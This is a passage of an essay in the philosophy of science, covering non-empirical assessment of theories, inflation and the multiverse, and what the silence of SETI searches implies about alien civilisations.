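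Sakurai's theory was wrong, and physicists now explain the strong force by a different gauge theory. But his was the first to combine several gauge forces in one set of equations, and it showed that they could coexist without changing each other's strengths, which helped the people who built the Standard Model. Ruiz de Olano concludes that a theory can lead to a viable one without being viable itself. This is a problem for Dawid, who counts the Standard Model's success as evidence that his three arguments identify viable theories. If physicists of that period used the arguments to choose what to work on, the success shows that they chose well, but most of the theories they chose could still have been false.

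Dawid doesn't think the two questions can be completely separated. In a 2018 paper that Ruiz de Olano quotes, he says it is inconsistent to let such arguments guide a scientist's choice of theory while denying that they bear on whether the theory is viable, since viability is the eventual goal. He adds that purely strategic reasons, such as convenience, are convincing only if the alternatives are about equally promising.

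He is right that probability matters to pursuit. A programme with no chance of leading anywhere is not worth pursuing, and if two programmes need the same resources and offer the same rewards, the one more likely to succeed is the better choice. But the relevant probability is that the work will lead to something viable, which can be much higher than the probability that the present theory is viable. By his own account, Sakurai's theory had practically no chance of being viable. So although evidence that a theory is viable is a reason to pursue it, the fact that good physicists are pursuing it is only weak evidence that it is viable.

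Ruiz de Olano credits the philosopher C. D. McCoy with a possible reply, that Sakurai's successes confirmed a wider family of gauge theories, some member of which turned out to be viable. Ruiz de Olano thinks this has some merit, but he doubts that anyone could say which theories belong to the family. The obvious repair to Sakurai's theory was to add the masses by hand, and Sakurai took this option seriously even though it would have broken the gauge symmetry that defined the family.

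### What a fair record would require

The same difficulty affects any attempt to count past successes. Ruiz de Olano, Dawid and McCoy, in *Non-Empirical Physics from a Historical Perspective*, point out that the meta-inductive argument makes a claim about history, and call for historians and philosophers to check such claims. Anyone who does so must first decide which theories count as similar to the one in question.

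A rough list of particles and effects that the Standard Model requires might include the weak force's "neutral currents" (interactions carried by the Z), the gluon, the W, the Z, the top quark and the Higgs boson. All six predictions succeeded. A list of proposals that go beyond the Standard Model might include proton decay at the rate theorists first predicted, partner particles at the LHC, black holes at CERN, and deviations from Newton's law of gravity below a millimetre. None of these four has succeeded. A simple way to estimate a success rate from so few cases is to add one imaginary success and one imaginary failure, which gives 88 percent for the first list, 17 percent for the second and 58 percent for the two combined. String theorists can cite the first rate because their theory shares methods with the Standard Model, while critics can cite the second because string theory goes so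 far beyond it.

It is also hard to decide what counts as a failure. Early grand unified theories led physicists to expect protons to last about 10³⁰ years on average. In 1983, an experiment found that they last at least 1.9 × 10³¹ years, and many physicists lost interest. Dawid and Wells think the original confidence was unjustified, because theorists had greatly underestimated the uncertainty in their calculations. In the early 1990s, better measurements of the forces, combined with supersymmetry, raised the estimated energy of unification by a factor of a hundred or more. The predicted lifetime grows with the fourth power of that energy, so a hundredfold increase makes the lifetime a hundred million times longer. New data supported this change, so it was more respectable than the adjustments to Vulcan's orbit. But the prediction physicists had trusted still failed in 1983, and that failure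 should count even if grand unification later proves right.

A defender of Dawid's method could exclude supersymmetry from the record on the grounds that its no-alternatives argument was never as strong as the one for the Higgs. Physicists knew of other possible ways to make the weak scale natural, such as a Higgs boson composed of smaller particles. The distinction is reasonable, but it would be more convincing if someone had drawn it before the LHC results. Otherwise a defender could exclude any failure by finding some way it differed from the successes.

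Whoever compiles the record should therefore choose the rule for inclusion before looking at how the theories turned out, and apply it to everything published in the field over some period, including forgotten proposals. For each theory, they would need to record which of the three arguments its supporters could make at the time, what result would count as success, and whether the supporters thought the theory probable or, like Sakurai, only worth working on. They would also need to record how confident people were. If physicists really gave the Higgs 95 percent and supersymmetry 70 percent, one success and one failure would not be very embarrassing, since predictions with a 70 percent probability fail three times in ten. Dawid and Wells's one in 40 is a judgement about the field, and this kind of count could replace it. For theories that are still untested, physicists could write down their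 probabilities now.

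## Other universes: regions no signal can reach

We can see only as far as light has had time to travel since the Big Bang. Space almost certainly continues beyond that limit, and some cosmologists think that conditions far enough away are very different, with different particle masses or force strengths, for example. They call a collection of such regions a multiverse, even if all the regions belong to one connected space. Most of them infer the multiverse from cosmic inflation, a theory about the first moments of our own region that has passed several observational tests. The dispute over the multiverse is largely about how much the evidence for inflation also supports it.

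### What inflation predicts

According to the theory, space went through a burst of accelerating expansion when the universe was about 10⁻³⁵ seconds old. A field called the inflaton filled space with energy that hardly thinned out as space grew, and in general relativity such energy makes expansion speed up. If $H$ is the rate of expansion, distances grow by a factor of $e$ (about 2.7) in each interval of $1/H$, and cosmologists usually suppose inflation lasted at least 60 such intervals. The field's energy then turned into hot particles, and the universe kept expanding in the ordinary way.

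In 1981 Alan Guth, who had been studying grand unified theories, pointed out that such a burst would solve two puzzles. The first is why space is very nearly flat, so that school geometry holds over vast distances. In ordinary expansion any curvature becomes more noticeable with time, so it must have been minute at the start. During inflation it shrinks as $1/(aH)^2$, where $a$ is the scale of distances and $H$ is the expansion rate, so growth in $a$ by a factor of $e^{60}$ reduces it about 10⁵²-fold. The second puzzle is why the cosmic microwave background, the radiation that hot gas gave off about 380,000 years after the Big Bang, has the same temperature in every direction to about one part in 100,000. With inflation, the places this radiation came from all began in one tiny region, whereas those on opposite sides of the sky would otherwise never have been in contact.

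Physicists soon found that inflation would also have stretched the field's quantum fluctuations to astronomical size, leaving slight variations in density from which galaxies could grow. These variations should be almost, but not exactly, equally strong at every scale, and their strengths should follow a bell curve. Inflation should also have produced gravitational waves. *Initial conditions for inflation* (2026) provides the table's values for the spectral index and the gravitational waves, which are the latest joint results. The table's other two values are final results from the Planck satellite, combined with galaxy surveys for the curvature.

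| Quantity | Usual prediction | Measured value |
|---|---|---|
| Curvature of space (0 if flat) | Very close to 0 | 0.0007 ± 0.0019 |
| Spectral index $n_s$ (1 if variations are equally strong at every scale) | Slightly below 1 | 0.9682 ± 0.0032 |
| Non-Gaussianity $f_{NL}$ (0 for an exact bell curve) | Close to 0 | −0.9 ± 5.1 |
| Gravitational waves relative to density variations, $r$ | Depends on the model | Below 0.034 |

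The spectral index is about ten standard deviations below 1, and an $f_{NL}$ of 5 would distort the variations by only about one part in ten thousand. Adding data from DESI, a large galaxy survey, raises the index to 0.9737 ± 0.0025. Such surveys don't measure the index directly, and their results for other quantities are mildly inconsistent with those from the background radiation. *Inflation in a nutshell* (2026) therefore leaves open whether the data require the higher value. The answer will help physicists choose among models of inflation, but both values are below 1.

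Inflation's prediction that space is flat was risky, because in the mid-1990s astronomers could find only about a third of the matter that a flat universe needs. But some theorists responded by building versions of inflation in which space is curved, so it isn't clear that finding curved space would have counted against the theory as heavily as finding flat space counted for it.

No one has detected primordial gravitational waves. In 2014 the team behind BICEP2, a telescope at the South Pole, announced that $r$, a measure of the waves' strength, was 0.20 and ruled out zero at 7 sigma. *Update on the Physics of the Cosmic Microwave Background (2015-2025)* (2026) recounts that a joint analysis with Planck then replaced the detection with an upper limit of 0.12, because the signal had come largely from dust in our galaxy. A 7-sigma signal is very unlikely to be due to chance, but its source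 can still be misidentified. The upper limit has since fallen to 0.033 in *First constraints on causal sources of primordial gravitational waves* (2026). This has ruled out many of the simplest models, but some surviving ones predict waves far too weak to detect. For example, the model in *Initial conditions for inflation* predicts an $r$ of about 0.0005.

### How one universe becomes many

Inflation ends in a region when the field there has rolled down to a low energy, but quantum fluctuations can keep it from ending everywhere. In each interval of $1/H$, the field rolls down by $\Delta\varphi = \dot\varphi/H$, where $\dot\varphi$ is its speed, and also jumps up or down at random by about $\delta\varphi = H/2\pi$. In the same interval, the region's volume grows by a factor of $e^3$, which makes about 20 regions of the original size, each with its own jump. If the jumps are larger than the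 roll, nearly half of these regions end up with more energy than the original had. New inflating regions then form faster than old ones stop inflating, so inflation never ends overall. *Dark Energy* (2011) gives this condition for "eternal inflation" and notes that physicists dispute whether it was ever met.

In another version, the field is stuck above its lowest energy and escapes only by quantum tunnelling. Bubbles of lower energy form and grow at nearly the speed of light, but the space between them expands faster, so they never fill it. Our observable universe would lie inside one bubble.

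In the simplest models, these "pocket universes" all have the same physics. The constants can vary between pockets only if the underlying theory has many stable or nearly stable states, as string theory seems to. Its extra dimensions can curl up in a huge number of ways, and each gives different values for quantities such as the mass of the Higgs boson. A possible state may never occur anywhere, but *Making predictions in the multiverse* (2011) explains that eternal inflation would produce pockets in every one of these states.

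The space between two pockets inflates faster than light can cross it, so no signal can pass between them. *A brief history of the multiverse* (Linde, 2015) describes these regions as so large that each behaves like a separate universe. The exception is a bubble that formed close enough to ours to collide with it, which would leave a circular mark in the background radiation. *Beyond Falsifiability* (Carroll, 2018) reports that cosmologists have looked for such marks and used the results to set limits on how often bubbles could form. The search could have found another universe, but it can't rule out their existence, because bubbles may be too rare to collide within our view.

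### What can be cut away

People often accept what a tested theory implies about things they can't observe. General relativity, for example, describes the inside of a black hole, although nobody who went there could report back. The blog post *Inflationary Perturbation* (2017) defends inflation by arguing that a theory with an observable consequence is testable even if it also has an unobservable one. *Testing the Everett Interpretation of Quantum Mechanics with Cosmology* (2014) argues that the multiverse is a prediction of falsifiable theories, not a theory itself.

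Evidence for a theory doesn't support everything that someone might attach to it. General relativity plus an undetectable angel predicts Mercury's orbit exactly as well as general relativity alone, but the orbit is no evidence for the angel. A useful test is to remove the unobserved part and see whether the theory becomes more complicated. Removing the angel doesn't complicate it. To remove the inside of a black hole, a physicist would have to add a rule that the equations stop at its edge, although nothing in the equations marks that edge as the end of space. The new theory would fit the same data, but it would be more complicated only to avoid the unobservable.

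Other regions of space differ in how easily they can be cut away. Space just beyond our view is like the inside of a black hole, since to remove it one must suppose that space stops or closes up near the limit of what we happen to see. Eternal inflation is much easier to remove. The ratio of jump to roll,

$$\frac{\delta\varphi}{\Delta\varphi} = \frac{H^2}{2\pi\dot\varphi},$$

also sets the strength of the density variations, which the background radiation shows to be about 5 × 10⁻⁵. During the part of inflation that left visible traces, the jumps were therefore some 20,000 times too small to keep it going for ever. Eternal inflation has to come from an earlier stage, about which the traces say almost nothing. *Scientific Realism and Primordial Cosmology* (2016) describes it as a prediction of a wide class of models but says that it isn't clear how generic it is. A physicist could change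 the theory at that earlier stage and keep every successful prediction. Pockets with different constants are easier still to remove, because they also depend on something like string theory's many states.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that there is an 80 percent chance that inflation happened, a 70 percent chance that it is eternal if it happened, and a 40 percent chance that the constants vary if it is eternal. The probability of a multiverse with varying constants is then about 22 percent. If new measurements made inflation certain, this would rise only to 28 percent. Raising it further would require evidence for one of the later steps.

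### Weinberg's prediction

The best candidate for such evidence is the cosmological constant, the energy of empty space. Simple estimates from quantum theory make it about 10^120 times larger than observations allow. In the 1980s most physicists assumed that some undiscovered principle made it exactly zero. In 1987 Steven Weinberg asked what value astronomers should expect to find if it varies from region to region.

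A selection effect limits the answer, because observers exist only where conditions allow them. A large negative value makes a universe collapse early, and a large positive one drives matter apart before gravity can gather it into galaxies. Weinberg calculated the upper limit. Suppose that at some early time matter has an average density $\rho$ and one patch is denser than average by a fraction $\delta$. The patch will collapse only if the energy density of empty space, $\rho_V$, satisfies

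$$\rho_V < \frac{500}{729}\,\rho\,\delta^3$$

As the young universe expands, $\rho$ falls as the cube of its size and $\delta$ grows in proportion to its size, so $\rho\,\delta^3$ is the same whichever early time one picks. If a galaxy formed when the universe was $1/(1+z)$ of its present size, there must be patches dense enough for a limit of $(\pi^2/3)(1+z)^3$ times today's average matter density. By 1987 astronomers had seen quasars, the bright centres of young galaxies, from when the universe was about a fifth of its present size. That makes $z$ about 4 and the limit about 400 times today's average matter density.

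Zero lies within the permitted range, but nothing in such a multiverse favours it. The range is so narrow compared with the values expected from quantum theory that any smooth distribution should be roughly flat across it. Most observers should then find a value not very far below the limit. Weinberg wrote that if observations excluded every value within a factor of 10 or 100 of the limit, selection would not explain why the constant is so small.

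In 1998 two teams observing distant exploding stars found that the expansion of the universe is accelerating. The simplest explanation is a cosmological constant with about 2.2 times the energy density of matter today. Weinberg had taken a non-zero value seriously when most of his colleagues did not, and the discovery made his argument famous. However, the observed value is nearly 200 times smaller than the limit of 400. If every value up to that limit were equally likely, the chance of finding one this small would be about half a percent.

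That calculation is too crude, since a universe near the limit would have far fewer galaxies than ours and so, presumably, fewer observers. In 1998 Hugo Martel, Paul Shapiro and Weinberg allowed for this by weighting each value of the constant by the fraction of matter that would end up in galaxies. They found a 5 to 12 percent chance of a value as small as the observed one. Later estimates have been less favourable. In 2018 Luke Barnes and colleagues simulated universes with constants up to 300 times ours and found that galaxy formation does not fall off sharply enough to explain our value by itself. In 2024 Daniele Sorini, John Peacock and Lucas Lombriser calculated how many stars would form for each value. They concluded that the median observer should find a constant 539 times ours, partly because small, early clumps can form stars even above Weinberg's limit. They put the chance of a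 value as low as ours at 0.5 percent.

All these estimates vary the cosmological constant and hold everything else fixed. If the strength of the early density variations, $\delta$, also differs between regions, the largest constant that lets galaxies form rises with the cube of $\delta$. Where the variations are ten times stronger, galaxies can form with a constant 1,000 times larger, so our small value may be even less typical.

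Carroll argues that the discovery rightly raised physicists' confidence in the multiverse. He is right that it nearly ruled out the favourite explanation, a principle that makes the constant zero, and so raised the combined probability of the others. How much each of them gained or lost depends on the estimates above. Suppose that before 1998 the zero principle had a probability of 70 percent, and that the multiverse and an unknown principle giving a small non-zero value had 15 percent each. If a value in the range astronomers found had a 10 percent chance under each of the remaining two, both rise to 50 percent. If it had only a 0.5 percent chance under the multiverse, the multiverse falls to about 5 percent, lower than before the discovery.

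### Typical observers and infinite numbers

Weinberg assumed that we are typical, as though someone had picked us at random from all the observers in the multiverse. Alexander Vilenkin called this assumption the principle of mediocrity. James Hartle and Mark Srednicki objected in 2007 that no such random choice took place. They imagined a theory that predicts a vast population of intelligent beings in Jupiter's atmosphere. It would be absurd to reject that theory without looking at Jupiter, merely because it would put humans in the minority.

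This is a good objection to using typicality to work out how many other observers there are. In Weinberg's case, some such assumption is harder to do without. If every value of the constant occurs somewhere, a theory can't predict what we will find unless it gives some idea of which values observers usually find. But even with the assumption, we still have to decide whom to count. Nobody knows how to count observers, so Martel and colleagues counted matter in galaxies instead, and Sorini and colleagues counted stars.

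Another difficulty is that eternal inflation produces infinitely many observers of every kind it allows, and two infinite totals have no definite ratio. If one counts the whole numbers in the order 1, 2, 3, 4, half of them seem to be even. If one instead takes two odd numbers for every even one (1, 3, 2, 5, 7, 4), which can continue without ever running out, only a third seem to be even. To get probabilities from an infinite multiverse, physicists must choose a counting rule, called a measure. *Eternal Inflation, past and future* (2007) presents the difficulty as how to extract any prediction for our own pocket from a theory that describes so many.

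One natural rule is to count everything that exists up to a certain time, then let that time increase without limit. However, general relativity has no preferred way to divide spacetime into moments, and according to *The Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Mind* (2007), the results depend strongly on the division chosen. One simple choice leads to the "youngness paradox". Inflating space grows so fast that each second produces more pockets than the second before, by a factor with around 10³⁷ digits. At any given time, nearly all observers would therefore live in pockets barely old enough to contain them, and we would be extremely unlikely to find ourselves in one that is 13.8 billion years old. Physicists have rejected this way of counting for that reason.

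They reject others because of Boltzmann brains, named after the nineteenth-century physicist Ludwig Boltzmann, who discussed whether our orderly world could be a random fluctuation. If the cosmological constant never changes, the universe will end up almost empty, with a temperature $T$ of about 2 × 10⁻³⁰ degrees above absolute zero. On the usual view, random fluctuations at that temperature would eventually assemble any object, including a brain with false memories of a life on Earth. The chance of a fluctuation of mass $m$ is roughly $e^{-mc^2/kT}$, where $c$ is the speed of light and $k$ is Boltzmann's constant. For a kilogram, the exponent is about −10⁶⁹. If the fluctuations continue for ever, such brains will still form, and they will outnumber the observers who evolved, because fluctuations would produce a whole planet with people on it far more rarely than a single brain.

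If we are typical, a model like this predicts that we are Boltzmann brains. Nearly all such brains would have incoherent experiences that end at once, so our orderly experience counts heavily against the model. A second argument relies less on typicality. If astronomy persuaded someone that they were probably a Boltzmann brain, they would have to conclude that their memories of astronomy were probably random, and they would lose their reason for accepting the model. The model could still be true, but nobody could have good grounds for believing it. Cosmologists therefore look for measures that give such brains little weight, or for models in which empty space decays before many can form. These requirements are sensible, but several measures meet them. And if physicists choose a measure because it makes us ordinary, they can't then count our being ordinary as a successful prediction.

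### Ellis and Silk against Carroll

Ellis and Silk (2014), in *Defend the integrity of physics*, protested that some physicists wanted to excuse elegant theories from experimental testing. Their main complaint about the multiverse was that it could explain the cosmological constant "no matter what astronomers observe", because every combination of values would occur somewhere. They granted that measuring the curvature of space could refute Leonard Susskind's version, but said this would not refute the many others. They proposed asking what possible evidence would persuade a theory's supporters to abandon it. If none would, they said, the theory isn't science. They also feared that a looser standard would help pseudoscientists at a time when politicians were already questioning climate research and evolution.

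Carroll replied that scientists have never judged theories by falsifiability alone. He imagines a theory identical to general relativity except that gravity becomes repulsive in the year 2100. It is just as falsifiable as Einstein's and fits the same data, but every sensible scientist would think it far less probable. He thinks scientists should judge the multiverse the same way, by giving it a prior probability and revising that as they learn more. In his view they have no choice, because the multiverse might exist, and whether it does affects how they should explain what they see. For example, a theorist who spends years looking for a formula that yields the cosmological constant is assuming that one exists, which is false if the constant varies from place to place.

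Carroll has the stronger argument about what counts as science. A rule that forbids physicists to consider a possibility can't help them find out whether it is true. But Ellis and Silk's complaint that a multiverse could explain any value is stronger than he allows. The method he recommends requires calculating how probable the evidence would be if there were a multiverse, and no one can do that without a measure. He lists the measure problem as a technical challenge and doubts that any experiment could settle which measure is right. He also thinks that a century from now the probability of a multiverse might still be anywhere between 0.2 and 0.8.

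### Does inflation deserve trust?

The measure problem also threatens inflation itself. If eternal inflation produces some pockets that look like ours and others that don't, it is unclear in what sense the theory predicted what we see. Anna Ijjas, Paul Steinhardt and Abraham Loeb raised this problem as part of an attack on inflation that began in 2013. They argued that Planck's data disfavoured the simplest models and that the remaining ones needed special starting conditions. They also said that theorists could now adjust inflation to fit anything, which put it outside normal science. Guth and his colleagues answered that individual models make definite predictions, and that it is enough for at least one well-motivated model to fit the data. Thirty-three physicists signed a 2017 letter defending the theory.

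The charge that inflation is flexible has merit. In *Establishing a Theory of Inflationary Cosmology*, Koberinski and Smeenk count well over 100 classes of even the simplest models, those with a single slowly rolling field. They also cite a proof that theorists can reproduce any history of expansion if they may freely choose how the field's energy depends on its value. They contrast inflation with the case for molecules, in which physicists used their first results to measure further details about the molecules. Inflation has not yet led to stable, specific discoveries of that sort, so Koberinski and Smeenk do not regard it as established.

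Dawid and the philosopher C. D. McCoy analysed the quarrel in 2023. They agree with Guth's side that testing models is enough to make inflation scientific, and that people can usefully test a theory while still working out what it implies. But if a theory can accommodate almost any result, agreement with the data gives little reason to trust it. They also reject the critics' view that inflation was respectable early on, when it had only simple models, and became disreputable later. The simple models are a subset of the inflationary models, so they can't be more probable than inflation as a whole. If the data can't make inflation probable, the data can't make the simple models probable either.

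Dawid and McCoy think that the weakness of inflation's rivals could be a reason to trust it. Suppose that inflation starts with a probability of 10 percent and, because it is flexible, gives only a 1 percent chance to the particular data astronomers found. If all other theories together also give those data a 1 percent chance, inflation stays at 10 percent. If long, failed searches make it reasonable to think that other theories give the data only a 0.05 percent chance, inflation rises to 69 percent. Here the no-alternatives argument supports inflation by making the data stronger evidence for it, so the argument still needs data. More precise data can strengthen the argument because they are harder for a rival to match. Dawid and McCoy leave it to physicists to judge whether the searches have been good enough.

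Wolf, in *Cosmological Inflation and Meta-Empirical Theory Assessment*, thinks it is too early to say so. Several rival theories replace inflation with a slow contraction followed by a bounce, and contraction also makes space flat and uniform. Physicists have had to modify gravity to avoid instabilities during the bounce and add a field to get the right density variations, so most cosmologists prefer inflation. But the rivals fit the data, and many predict no detectable gravitational waves from the early universe. Observers have found none so far.

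Wolf does find the unexpected-explanation argument strong, because physicists had not designed inflation to account for the density variations. Dawid and McCoy support the meta-inductive argument by citing the success of particle physics and of general relativity on cosmic scales, but Wolf replies that physicists don't need inflation as they needed the Higgs boson. The Big Bang theory fits the observations without inflation if one accepts rather special starting conditions. He concludes that inflation's merits are good reasons to pursue it, but not yet a compelling meta-empirical case for thinking it viable. Detecting primordial gravitational waves with the right pattern could change that, since inflation's rivals and the plain Big Bang theory would have difficulty explaining them.

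Dawid and McCoy also mention that the multiverse might explain the cosmological constant, which would be another unexpected explanation in inflation's favour. But a good meta-empirical case for inflation would not by itself support the existence of other universes. Because Dawid defines confirmation in terms of viability, his method can't support a claim that has no consequences for any possible data. Suppose two versions of inflation agree about everything observable, but only one includes other pockets. If either is viable, so is the other, and the rules for counting rivals treat them as a single theory. No failed search for alternatives could favour one over the other, so someone who prefers the version with other pockets needs another reason, such as the awkwardness of cutting them out of the theory. The method can apply, though, to a multiverse theory that predicts collision marks in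 the background radiation or a definite probability for each value of the cosmological constant.

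## Alien civilisations: what a silent sky shows

Civilisations elsewhere in our galaxy, if there are any, could send signals that reach us, so astronomers can look for them. The search for extraterrestrial intelligence, or SETI, began in 1960, when the American astronomer Frank Drake pointed a radio telescope at two nearby stars. Since then, according to *Undetected past contacts with technological species* (2026), astronomers have made more than 200 searches for technosignatures, observable signs of technology such as artificial radio signals. No technosignature has been confirmed, and ours is still the only known technological civilisation.

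### A claim that no search can refute

"There is a civilisation somewhere" is a bare existence claim, so no finite number of empty searches can refute it. Seth Shostak, a leading SETI astronomer, accepts this in Counterbalance's *Doing the Experiment*, where he says that SETI "is not falsifiable" and is more like exploration than experiment. He adds that a discovery would prove him right, but nothing could prove his opponents right. *SETI* (2003) raises a different worry, that the field extrapolates from a single case, human intelligence, which arose by one particular evolutionary path.

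The usual reply is that each search tests a much narrower claim. According to *How Much SETI Has Been Done?* (Wright, Kanodia and Lubar, 2018), one survey of 692 nearby stars ruled out any transmitter near those stars that was, at the time of the observations, sending us a continuous signal in a very narrow band somewhere between 1.1 and 1.9 gigahertz, with an effective power of at least 5.2 × 10¹² watts. That is about half the effective power of the radar that the Arecibo observatory in Puerto Rico used for studying planets.

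Limits like this can be informative even when they sound weak. The first upper limit physicists set on the number of neutrinos coming from the Sun was far above the number anyone expected. A reviewer compared the experiment to standing on a mountain, reaching for the Moon, and concluding that the Moon was more than eight feet away. Wright and colleagues answer that prehistoric people probably did just that, and learned something important. *Type III Societies (Apparently) Do Not Exist* (2016) makes a similar point about SETI: as far as anyone knew in 1960, the universe could have been full of aliens. A later survey of 100,000 galaxies found none in which a civilisation was using more than 85 percent of the starlight. In *Strategies and Advice for the Search for Extraterrestrial Intelligence* (2021), the astronomer Jason Wright urges the field to imitate physicists who look for dark matter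 particles. They can't exclude every possible particle, but each new instrument lets them exclude more.

Kipping and Wright (2023), in *Deconstructing Alien Hunting*, compare the hypothesis that none of the targets has aliens with the hypothesis that some fraction of them does, treating every fraction from 0 to 1 as equally likely. If the detector is perfect, $N$ empty targets favour the first hypothesis by $N + 1$ to 1, so nine favour it by ten to one, which statisticians often call strong evidence. But this calculation assumes that if aliens exist, they live on average at half of the targets. If they live around only one star in a million, nine empty results are almost certain anyway, so they are practically no evidence against aliens.

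So the narrow claims are scientific by Popper's standard, and the broad one can still lose probability, as Vulcan's existence did.

### The argument from large numbers

People who expect to find life elsewhere usually argue from the number of places where it could be. Our galaxy has hundreds of billions of stars and many billions of planets, and they infer that some of those planets must have life. Cowie (2025), in *Optimism in the Search for Extraterrestrial Life?*, calls this the Big Numbers Argument and finds it in the remarks of two British astronauts. He thinks it fails for the reasons that the philosopher Roy Mash gave in 1993 against a version about intelligent life. Cowie discusses simple life, but if simple life is rare, civilisations must be too.

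The number of sites is useful only with some idea of the chance that life starts at each one. A person with a hundred billion different lottery tickets will probably win if there are 120 billion possible numbers, but has practically no chance if there are 10¹⁰⁰⁰. Nobody has a sample of inhabited planets from which to estimate the chance that life starts, and nobody knows the chemical steps by which it started on Earth.

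One way to fill the gap is to assume that Earth is a typical planet. Cowie objects that the same reasoning would imply that typical planets have shoelaces, since Earth does. Earth is also not a random sample, because a selection effect guarantees that anyone who asks the question will be on a planet with life, however rare such planets are. Another way is to point out that water and the chemical elements of life are common in space. They are necessary for life, but, as with Cowie's example of spaghetti bolognese, that doesn't make them sufficient.

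The best version of the argument starts from how early life appeared, within several hundred million years of Earth's formation 4.5 billion years ago. This suggests that life starts easily, just as someone who wins a weekly lottery in the first week has reason to suspect that few people entered. But intelligence took about four billion more years to evolve. If it usually takes that long, life must start early on any planet where intelligence evolves, because otherwise the planet's star will make it uninhabitable first. Cowie doubts that anyone can generalise about that timescale from one planet, and his main objection is instead that the answer in the published calculations depends mostly on the prior probability.

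Suppose, with invented numbers, that life had to start in Earth's first 2 billion years for us to be here, and that it started in the first 200 million. If life starts easily, such an early start is almost certain. If life is extremely unlikely to start, it was about equally likely to do so at any time in those 2 billion years, so the chance of such an early start is 10 percent. The early start multiplies the odds that life starts easily by ten. Someone who began with a probability of 50 percent should move to 91 percent, but someone who began with 0.1 percent should move only to 1 percent. Even the first person has learned only how easily life starts on Earth, because no one knows which of Earth's conditions mattered.

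Cowie is right that none of this justifies confidence that life is common, but it doesn't justify confidence that life is rare either. He mentions estimates of one in 10 to the power of hundreds or even thousands for life assembling itself from random combinations of its ingredients, but these apply only if there is no easier chemical route. The chance of life starting at each site is unknown and could lie anywhere in an enormous range.

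### The Drake equation

In 1961 Drake broke the problem into factors, as an agenda for a meeting. The number $N$ of civilisations in our galaxy that we could detect is

$$N = R_* \, f_p \, n_e \, f_l \, f_i \, f_c \, L$$

Here $R_*$ is the number of stars that form each year, $f_p$ is the fraction of stars with planets, and $n_e$ is the number of habitable planets per star with planets. $f_l$ is the fraction of habitable planets on which life starts, $f_i$ is the fraction of those on which intelligence evolves, and $f_c$ is the fraction of intelligent species that we could detect. $L$ is the number of years such a species remains detectable.

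Astronomers have measured the first two factors fairly well, but the last four are guesses. Published values of $N$ range from 0.0003 to 100 million. *Strategies and Advice for the Search for Extraterrestrial Intelligence* defends the equation as a guide to thinking and says Drake never meant anyone to solve it. Used that way, the equation shows that a great many civilisations could exist, but not that they do.

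Many people have nevertheless multiplied their best guesses, obtained a large number of civilisations, and wondered why we see none. This is the Fermi paradox, after the physicist Enrico Fermi, who asked colleagues in 1950 where everybody was. *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* (Sandberg, Drexler and Ord, 2018) argues that the puzzle comes from treating the guesses as if they were certain.

They illustrate this with a toy example. Suppose that the probability of a civilisation arising at a given star is the product of nine factors, each equally likely to take any value from 0 to 0.2. The best guess for each factor is 0.1, and the product of nine such guesses is one in a billion. In a galaxy of 100 billion stars, we should expect 100 civilisations, and the chance of finding none is about $e^{-100}$, or $3.7 \times 10^{-44}$.

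But nobody in the example knows that the factors are all 0.1. If a computer draws each factor at random from its range, multiplies them, and repeats this many times, 21.45 percent of the simulated galaxies are empty, because a few low factors are enough to bring the expected number of civilisations below one. Half of all draws give fewer than nine civilisations. The average is still 100 because a minority of galaxies are very crowded, with about 50,000 civilisations if every factor is close to 0.2.

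Sandberg and colleagues then apply the same idea to the Drake equation. They first draw each factor at random from the values that other researchers have published. This gives a 30 percent chance that we are alone in the galaxy and a 10 percent chance that we are alone in the observable universe. (They count us as alone in the galaxy when $N$ is below 1, and in the observable universe when it is below $10^{-10}$.)

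Researchers' guesses may be closer together than the evidence warrants, so they also make their own estimate of the uncertainty. Most of it lies in how often life starts. They write

$$f_l = 1 - e^{-\lambda V t}$$

where $V$ is the volume of suitable material on a planet, $t$ is the time available, and $\lambda$ is the rate at which life starts per unit of volume and time. The time is uncertain by a factor of a thousand, and the volume by a factor of at least 10²⁰. The rate is worse, because the time needed to hit on a working molecule by blind trial grows exponentially with the molecule's size, and no one knows how large the first one had to be or how much of the search was blind. They represent the product $\lambda V t$ by a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, centred on one origin of life per planet, with a standard deviation of 50 orders of magnitude.

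The average $N$ is then 27 million, but there is a 52 percent chance that we are alone in the galaxy and a 38 percent chance that we are alone in the observable universe. How much the silence raises these probabilities depends on what we take it to consist of.

| What we take into account | Alone in the galaxy | Alone in the observable universe |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 52% | 38% |
| No signals from 1,000 stars | 53% | 39% |
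| No civilisation within 59 light years | 57% | 42% |
| No civilisation using most of its galaxy's starlight, in 100,000 galaxies | 66% | 54% |
| No civilisation has ever settled our part of the galaxy | 99.6% | 85% |

The lesson about multiplying best guesses holds regardless of these numbers, which depend heavily on the width of the bell curve. Half of the curve lies below one origin of life per planet, and the curve is so wide that most of that half would leave us alone in the observable universe. With a standard deviation of 5 orders of magnitude instead of 50, the 38 percent would be about 1 percent. Optimism about the rest of the equation makes little difference. With every other factor at its most optimistic published value, Sandberg and colleagues still get a 41 percent chance that we are alone in the galaxy, and 32 percent for the observable universe. The result therefore depends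 mainly on whether we really know so little about the origin of life, and Cowie's survey of the arguments suggests that we might.

In their model, silence greatly reduces the estimate of how often life starts but hardly changes the estimate of how long civilisations last, because the first was much more uncertain. If the model is right, silence gives us little reason to infer, as people sometimes do, that civilisations soon destroy themselves and that ours will too.

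### When silence counts as evidence

A simpler formula shows what makes silence informative. Let $q$ be the prior probability that detectable civilisations exist, and let $s$ be the chance that the searches so far would have found one if they do. If they exist, the probability of silence is $1 - s$. If they don't, silence is certain, leaving aside false alarms. By Bayes' theorem, the probability that they exist, given silence, is

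$$\frac{q(1-s)}{q(1-s) + (1-q)} = \frac{q(1-s)}{1-qs}$$

Suppose $q$ is 0.5. If $s$ is 0.9, silence lowers the probability to about 0.09. If $s$ is 0.01, the probability stays at about 0.50. The calculation is the same as for Vulcan, where each eclipse search had an $s$ of 0.8.

Nobody can work out $s$ from the telescope alone. *Quantifying the Fermi paradox via passive SETI* (2025) examines how likely it is that we would have noticed a signal by now if a given number of civilisations in our galaxy were sending them. The answer also depends on what they send and how often. *Dual-Backend Multibeam Position Switching Targeted SETI Observations toward Nearby Active Planet-Hosting Systems* (2025) separates two unknowns: the fraction $f$ of planetary systems with radio technology, and the probability $\mathcal{P}$ of detecting a signal from such a system during the observation. If $N$ is now the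 number of systems searched, the chance of finding nothing is $(1 - f\mathcal{P})^N$, so an empty search limits only the product of the two. For 692 stars, the product is below about 0.43 percent with 95 percent confidence. This could mean that fewer than one star in 200 has a transmitter, or that 43 percent of them do and we had a 1 percent chance of noticing each.

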